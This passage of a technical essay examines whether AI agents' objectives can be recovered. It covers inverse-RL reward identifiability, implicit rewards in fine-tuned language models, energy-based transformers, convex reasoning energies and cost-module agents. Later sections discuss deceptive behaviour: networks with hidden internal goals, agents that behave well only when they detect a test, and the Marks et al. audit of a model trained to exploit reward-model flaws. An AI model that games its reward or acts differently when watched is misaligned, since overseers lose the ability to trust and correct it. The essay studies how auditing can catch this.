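An analyst can also make the reward unique by ruling out most candidates in advance. Economists usually do this by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If "stay" always earns 0 in the two-state example, then V(A) is 16.09, V(B) is 6.93, and switching earns 9.63 in A and −8.25 in B. If "switch" always earns 0 instead, then staying earns −1.16 in A and −0.22 in B. These rewards imply very different preferences, but both fit the policy perfectly, so the result can be trusted only as far as the reason for choosing the fixed action. "Do nothing" might be a sensible choice for a machine that uses no power when idle.

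*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) restricts the reward in other ways, by assuming that most of its entries are zero or that it has a simple matrix structure. Sparsity would not identify the reward in the two-state example, because both of the rewards just described have two zeros out of four entries. The free potential has one number per state, which is usually enough to set one entry per state to zero. Sparsity can therefore help only if the true reward has more zeros than there are states.

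Another restriction is that the reward depends only on the state, so the formula has to give the same reward for both actions in each state. In A this requires V(B) − V(A) to be 1.54, but in B, where the agent chooses each action half the time, it requires the difference to be zero. No reward of this kind explains the agent's behavior. The data can therefore contradict this assumption, which is an advantage over fixing the reward of one action. If the agent had left B only 20% of the time, both states would have required a difference of 1.54, and the reward for being in B would have been higher than the reward for being in A by the same amount.

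Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind still isn't always unique. Suppose that an agent alternates between day and night whatever it does. Adding 1 to the reward for every daytime state and subtracting 1/γ from the reward for every night-time state doesn't change the policy, because each gain is followed by a discounted loss of the same size. Call two states linked if an agent can move to either of them from the same state. To rule out this ambiguity, chains of links must connect all the states. With deterministic transitions, this condition is necessary and sufficient.

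*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds the restriction to state-only rewards into a network with two parts. The first, g(s), is the reward and takes only the state as input. The second, h, enters only as γh(s′) − h(s), so it can absorb any potential shaping. An analyst can then read g separately. Two parts alone would not ensure this separation. If g also took the action as input, it could absorb the shaping itself, and nothing in training would keep the reward in g and the shaping in h.

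The method also requires the environment to meet certain conditions, which Cao and colleagues found imprecise and, on some readings, insufficient. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the training algorithm also matters, and uses one algorithm to recover the reward and another to train an agent on that reward in a new environment.

### Storing the reward inside the agent

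The most direct way to make a policy reveal its reward is to give the agent an explicit reward and a fixed program that plans with it. Nobody has to infer the reward from behaviour, because the agent uses it to choose every action. The structured controllers for vehicle fleets and inventories discussed earlier come close to this design. Behavior Learning also stores an explicit score, but for single responses rather than plans over time.

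The design works only if the stored reward is the sole source of the agent's preferences. Planning many steps ahead takes a lot of computation, so practical agents often plan a few steps and use a learned value network to estimate the rest. Suppose the two-state agent looks one step ahead and adds 0.9 times the output of such a network to the reward. It behaves the same with the first reward and equal values for A and B as it does with the second reward and a value of 10 for B. An auditor therefore also has to check that the value network's output at each state agrees with what the stored reward implies. If the program instead computes the values from the reward, the agent has no other source of preferences, but the program must do the computation that the value network was meant to avoid.

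A stored reward can also be read exactly and still differ from the reward of the people whose demonstrations trained the network. If developers train the reward part on demonstrations from one environment, every row of the two-state table fits equally well, and the random starting weights may decide which one the network stores. An analyst who then reads a reward of 9.31 for leaving B learns this agent's reward and how it would plan after a switch jams, but not necessarily the demonstrators' reward.

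## Whether the approach can reach language-model agents

Few agents that companies now deploy have a stored reward that anyone could read. Most are language models running in a loop. A program gives the model a prompt, and the model writes text one token at a time. When the text contains a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the prompt. The agent acts only by choosing tokens, so an objective built into it has to score text.

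### The energy every language model already has

For each possible next token v, the last layer of a language model computes a number z_v, called a logit. The model then chooses v with probability

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

A language model's softmax over its next-token logits z_v is the Gibbs distribution that Behavior Learning uses, with −z_v as the energy, so every ordinary language model has an exact objective without any constraint on its weights. Dai and Du note that the energies of successive tokens add up, so the energy of a whole response is the sum of −log p over its tokens. Unlike image energies, this energy has no unknown normalising constant, because the probabilities at each step already sum to 1.

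Computing this energy lets an auditor find that a model would write a certain dangerous command once in a billion attempts, without sampling a billion responses. But the energy is defined for an exact string of words, and people care about what the words mean. Suppose someone asks an agent whether it will delete a file. It has a 60% chance of starting with "Yes" and continuing with one of ten equally likely endings, and a 40% chance of writing "No" and stopping. Each "Yes" response has an energy of 2.81, and "No" has an energy of 0.92. The agent usually agrees, yet the response with the lowest energy is a refusal. A program that always picks the most likely next token would start with "Yes", so it would not produce the lowest-energy response.

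An auditor can also learn little about an agent's goals from the energy. One agent might report a failed test because training made it prefer honest reports, and another because it predicts that someone will check. If both write the report with probability 99%, their energies for it are identical. The energies differ only in situations where nobody will check, and the auditor has to think of those situations and describe them convincingly in a prompt.

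### The reward implied by fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on human preferences, and the change in its probabilities defines a reward. Let π_ref be the model before this training and r(x, y) a reward for response y to prompt x. A common aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

where both averages are over the responses of π. The second term penalises drift from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

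π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for r and substituting the result turns the aim into

β log Z(x) − β E[log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x))]

The remaining average is never negative and is zero only if π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Its reward is therefore

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in 2023 to train language models without a separate reward model, a method called direct preference optimisation. They assumed that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels, and developers can adjust π directly to fit the preferences. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the model's implicit reward. If fine-tuning moves two responses from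 50% each to 80% and 20%, and β is 0.1, their implicit rewards differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14.

Nuti and colleagues had to fit a network to get a relative reward from two diffusion models, but with language models the calculation is exact and needs only the two models' probabilities. It still misses any flaw that the original model already had. The derivation also holds for any π with positive probabilities, whatever process produced them. If an engineer added random noise to the weights, the formula would return a reward for which the damaged model is optimal, so the existence of an implicit reward is not evidence that training instilled one.

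In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well implicit rewards carry over to new wording. They trained four small language models to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree, using four handwritten examples of each. On those responses, the implicit reward ranked every pair correctly. On paraphrases, it was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. An explicit reward model, which reads a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, was right every time.

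A simplified case explains part of this. Suppose responses are single tokens and training changes only the last layer. The comparison between "Yes" and "No" depends on the difference between their logits, so training changes only the weights for those two tokens. The implicit reward therefore ranks "Sure" and "Nope" equally, however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues show that with longer responses, raising the probability of one response can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, which is how accuracy can fall below 50%.

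The implicit reward still correctly describes how training changed the model's probabilities. But an auditor who tried only the original wording would conclude that training made the model more agreeable, while one who tried only the paraphrases would conclude the opposite. In larger tests on six models with up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones on paraphrased or translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

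### Reading a reward out of the logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, read a reward from a single model, with no reference model and no preference data. They treat the logits as action values Q, as if the people who wrote the training text had been following a soft-optimal policy. Without discounting, the earlier formula for the reward behind such a policy gives a token a that extends the text s to s′ the reward log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′). The policy alone doesn't determine V, but the logits appear to, as log Σ_w exp(z_w), where z_w is the logit of token w. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, and adding the same amount to every logit at s′ changes V(s′) without changing the probabilities, so rewards for single tokens are partly arbitrary. *LC-ERD* (2026) argues that the recovered reward is nevertheless unique because it is the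 smallest one, by a standard measure of size, that fits the data. Choosing the smallest reward does make the answer unique, but the true reward need not be the smallest.

Over a whole response, all the V terms cancel except the one for the prompt. For a given prompt, the total reward is therefore the log-probability of the response plus a constant, so Li and colleagues' method ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. They acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of the writers' policy is not enough to recover the true reward, and they aim only to predict which of two responses is better.

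For single responses, the cancellation removes the ambiguity that affects other agents. It fails once an agent uses tools with uncertain results, such as a test that may pass or fail. As with the button that leads to one of two outcomes, the agent's choices depend only on the average reward, not on how much more a pass is worth than a failure. An auditor would want to know that difference, because it is how much a coding agent values working code.

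Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better than the other. With a 7-billion-parameter model and no further training, it scored 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best trained reward model in their comparison and 64.6% for the best other method that needed no training. It did much better than the trained model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but worse on mathematics, code and safety. On the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, about what guessing would give.

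The reward also changed with the instructions. It identified the preferred response in 77% of academic cases when the system prompt described academic preferences, and in 32% when the prompt described literary ones. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, since users can adjust the reward without retraining. For an auditor, it means that the weights contain a different objective for every prompt, and an agent's prompt grows with each command it runs.

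When Li and colleagues trained a mathematics model to maximise its own recovered reward, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They describe these results as initial and warn that a model trained this way may amplify its own biases. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports the related problem that rewards based on a model's own confidence favour trivial text. This is expected, because the token with the highest log-probability is the most predictable one. The paper's proposed correction compares a specialist model with a generalist one, so it needs a reference model again.

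### Predicting text by descending an energy

Instead of interpreting the probabilities of an ordinary model, developers can build the prediction itself around an energy. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train a transformer that takes a context x and a candidate prediction y and returns one number, E(x, y). For text, the candidate represents a probability distribution over the next token. It starts as random noise, and each step moves it downhill:

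y ← y − α∇E(x, y)

After two or three steps, the training program compares y with the real next token and adjusts the weights to bring them closer.

Gladstone and colleagues compared these models with ordinary transformers trained on the same text. The energy-based models started from worse performance but improved faster as data, batch size or depth increased, with a scaling rate up to 35% higher. Their advantage in scaling rate was slight when measured against computation. In one comparison of small models, the energy-based model had a perplexity of 33.4 on its training distribution, against 31.4 for the ordinary one (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). It did better on three of four other datasets, including 43.3 against 49.6 on school mathematics problems.

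Once trained, the model can use more computation on a hard token by taking more steps, or by making several predictions and keeping the one with the lowest energy. Together, these methods reduced perplexity by up to 29%. In models trained on little data, however, choosing from ten predictions was sometimes worse than choosing from two. Gladstone and colleagues think the larger search found predictions with misleadingly low energy. The problem shrank with more training data. Controlling an agent through a learned objective carries the same risk, because a harder search finds more of the objective's errors.

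Training with two steps takes about 6.7 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer of the same size, and training with more than three steps was unstable. The models also blurred images when a caption fitted many different pictures, apparently because training shapes the energy into a single bowl around all of them.

Gladstone and colleagues report good scaling up to 800 million parameters, and expect the advantage to hold for models about 1,000 times larger than theirs. Later work has done little to test this. The language comparison in *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) used an Energy-Based Transformer with six blocks, which took about 17 hours to train on one graphics card. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained energy-based language models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters. At every size, their models predicted text better than ordinary ones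 after the same number of training tokens, but did more computation per token.

The case for a recoverable objective is weaker for the larger models of Pu and colleagues. Their energy function scores a hidden vector rather than tokens. This vector starts as random noise and takes one gradient step in the direction that lowers the energy. An ordinary next-token layer then uses the vector and the context to choose the token. With a single step, the training loss depends on the slope of the energy at the random starting point and not on its value at the refined vector, so the loss does not require the refined vector to have a low energy, although Pu and colleagues describe an energy landscape in which favourable tokens have lower energy. An auditor would still look at the logits to find out which token such a model ranks highest.

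An Energy-Based Transformer scores each prediction with an energy that measures how predictable the text is. Gladstone and colleagues found low energies for words like "the" and "but", and high ones for "fox" and "problem". The energy is useful for judging how uncertain the model is, but we can learn no more about an agent's goals from it than from log-probability.

### Convex energies on reasoning problems

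Energies look more like goals when the task is to satisfy explicit requirements. *Convex Compositional Reasoning Models* (Roketlishvili, Semenov and colleagues, 2026) applies input-convex networks to puzzles with such requirements. Its method, Convex Compositional Energy Minimization, learns a small energy function for one local rule, such as "no two queens in this row", and adds copies of it for every row, column and diagonal. A sum of convex energies is convex, so a larger puzzle adds no poor local minima.

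The method makes the problem continuous by letting a square hold a fraction of a queen, as long as each row and column adds up to one. It minimises the total energy over such boards, then places a queen on the square with the largest fraction in each row. The table shows the percentage of results that were valid solutions.

| Board | 1 start | 8 starts | 64 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 28 | 98 | 100 |
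| 8 × 8 | 13 | 51 | 100 |
| 10 × 10 | 4 | 20 | 82 |

Although the problem is convex, it needs 64 starting points. Roketlishvili and colleagues explain that the extra starts help to find a board that rounds well, not to escape local minima. The 4 × 4 puzzle, for example, has exactly two solutions, which are mirror images of each other. If a convex energy is lowest at both, it must be equally low at their average, a board with half a queen on two squares in every row. The minimisation can therefore reach the lowest energy and still leave a tie that rounding may resolve wrongly.

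With 64 starts, the method solved all 100 of the 8 × 8 boards. The published result for an earlier method with unrestricted energies was 97, but Roketlishvili and colleagues got 75 when they ran its public code. Their method also left fewer conflicts than the earlier one in all eight families of graph-colouring problems, though neither method found a valid colouring in two of the families. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, their method satisfied 99.59% of the clauses, compared with 99.85% for the unrestricted energy, and solved about 70% of the formulas completely. They acknowledge that convexity can be too restrictive, and they did not test the method on language tasks.

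These energies can be audited far more thoroughly than a language model's objective. A 3-SAT clause involves three true-or-false variables, each of which may appear negated, so there are eight types of clause and eight ways to fill in each. An auditor could list all 64 energies on one page and check that the network penalises only the eight combinations that violate their clause. The overall objective is a sum of such terms. The check is easy because people had already divided the problem into clauses, and nobody knows how to divide "be a helpful assistant" in the same way.

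### Agents with a separate cost module

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed in 2022 to build whole agents around an explicit cost. In his design, a learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and the agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The designers fix one part of the cost module, and training does not change it. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future costs so the agent does not have to simulate everything to the end.

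Meta demonstrated part of this design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on video. Robot arms used it to pick up and move objects by searching for actions whose predicted result resembled a picture of the goal. The search minimizes the distance between two lists of numbers that a network computes from images. A person can state this objective in one sentence, but the network determines which differences between images count as large. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company to develop such systems. Moving objects with a robot arm is very different from the work that language-model agents do, such as writing software.

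The closest counterpart in current practice is to sample several responses from a language model and keep the one that a separate verifier scores highest. Dai and Du treat this as a search for a response with low energy. The verifier is an explicit objective, but the language model's own tendencies still largely determine what the agent does. Choosing among 16 samples can make any given response at most 16 times as likely, so a good response that the model writes once in a million attempts stays very rare whatever its score. The verifier also cannot remove a flaw that all 16 responses share.

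### An objective inside the network

The main objection to all of these designs is that an energy at the output does not expose an objective pursued inside the network that computes it. Hubinger and colleagues worried in 2019 about networks that learn to search internally for ways to achieve a goal of their own. Such a network could compute an energy as easily as it computes an action. Take any agent at all, let h(x) be the action that it chooses in situation x, and define

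E(x, y) = |y − h(x)|²

This energy is convex in y, like the earlier example (y − sin x)², so input-convex networks allow it. Its exact minimum is the agent's action. But like the bottle cap's objective, it amounts to "do what h does". If h behaves well only when it detects a test, the energy will favour good behaviour only in tests.

One possible reply is to define an energy for the network's internal processing too. Gladstone and colleagues compute their energy with a standard transformer, whose layers are not themselves steps of descent on an energy. *NRGPT* (2025) follows the Energy Transformer and derives the transformer block from an energy, so that the processing inside the model is also a descent. This leaves less of the computation unexplained, but the energy now scores lists of thousands of internal numbers that have no everyday meaning. A hidden goal could be part of that energy,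 and an auditor would still have to recognise it.

A better reply is to make the learned objective small and put the search in a program that people wrote. Hubinger and colleagues themselves suggest that the more searching a system does explicitly, the less a network gains by learning to search internally. The 3-SAT energies are an extreme case, since a network that sees three variables at a time has no room to represent a plan. In a cost-module agent, the complicated part is the world model, and an auditor can compare its predictions with what happens. If the world model wrongly predicted good results from seizing control of a server, the agent would behave much as if it preferred to do so, but tests could reveal the error.

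This reply is convincing for narrow systems, but a general assistant's score has to depend on whether text is honest, useful or dangerous. So far only large networks can evaluate that, and the objection then applies to the evaluating network.

### Reading finished models instead

The alternative is to train the most capable model and look for its objective afterwards. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to exploit invented flaws in the reward models used for training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model also exploited invented flaws that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth, which could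 converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

The successful teams described the model's objective in words, saying that it does what it believes reward models like, even when users would not like it. No energy or log-ratio discussed so far yields such a description. However, the result comes from one model with one planted objective, and some of the evidence was in training data that outside auditors may never see. The same methods might not find an objective that a model had acquired by accident.

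Lindsey's December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team reports similar results for production models. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For today's agents, these tools are still more informative than an exact energy because they at least address what the network is computing.

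### An experiment to compare the two approaches

Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on agents with equal skill, although small agents would be enough for a first test. The agents could fetch goods in a simulated warehouse. The experimenters would give each agent a secret reward with random weights on features such as speed, energy use, damage and the colour of the doors it passes through. During training, some of these features would always occur together, as "red" and "door" do in the mazes of Hubinger and colleagues. For half of the agents, one weight would apply only when a rare cue is present.

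The experimenters would train three designs on these rewards: an ordinary transformer, a transformer that scores actions with an energy, and a planner with a stored reward network. They would keep only agents whose average rewards are within a few per cent of each other. Without this step, a less capable agent might be easier to read simply because it does less.

Auditors would then get equal time with each agent. Some would see only its behaviour, while others would also have its energy or stored reward, or interpretability tools for its internal activity. They would all predict the agent's choices in new warehouses where the likely objectives favour different choices, such as ones where the doors have changed colour. These predictions should be scored against the agent's actual choices, because the agent may not have learned the reward that the experimenters planted. A second score could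 measure how well the auditors recover the planted weights.

The crucial comparison is with auditors who see only behaviour. If auditors who also have the energy predict no better, the exact objective has added nothing. If access to the stored reward helps but access to the energy does not, the benefit comes from separating the reward from the rest of the agent, and developers could do that without convex networks. If the interpretability tools do best, there is little reason to accept the constraints.

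The experiment would need about 80 agents in each group to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one. Marks and colleagues studied only one agent. The experiment should also cover several network sizes, because small unconstrained networks are easier to interpret than large ones. Testing only small networks could make unconstrained agents look more transparent than they would be in practice. With language models, the comparison could currently go up to about a billion parameters, the size of the largest model that Pu and colleagues trained.
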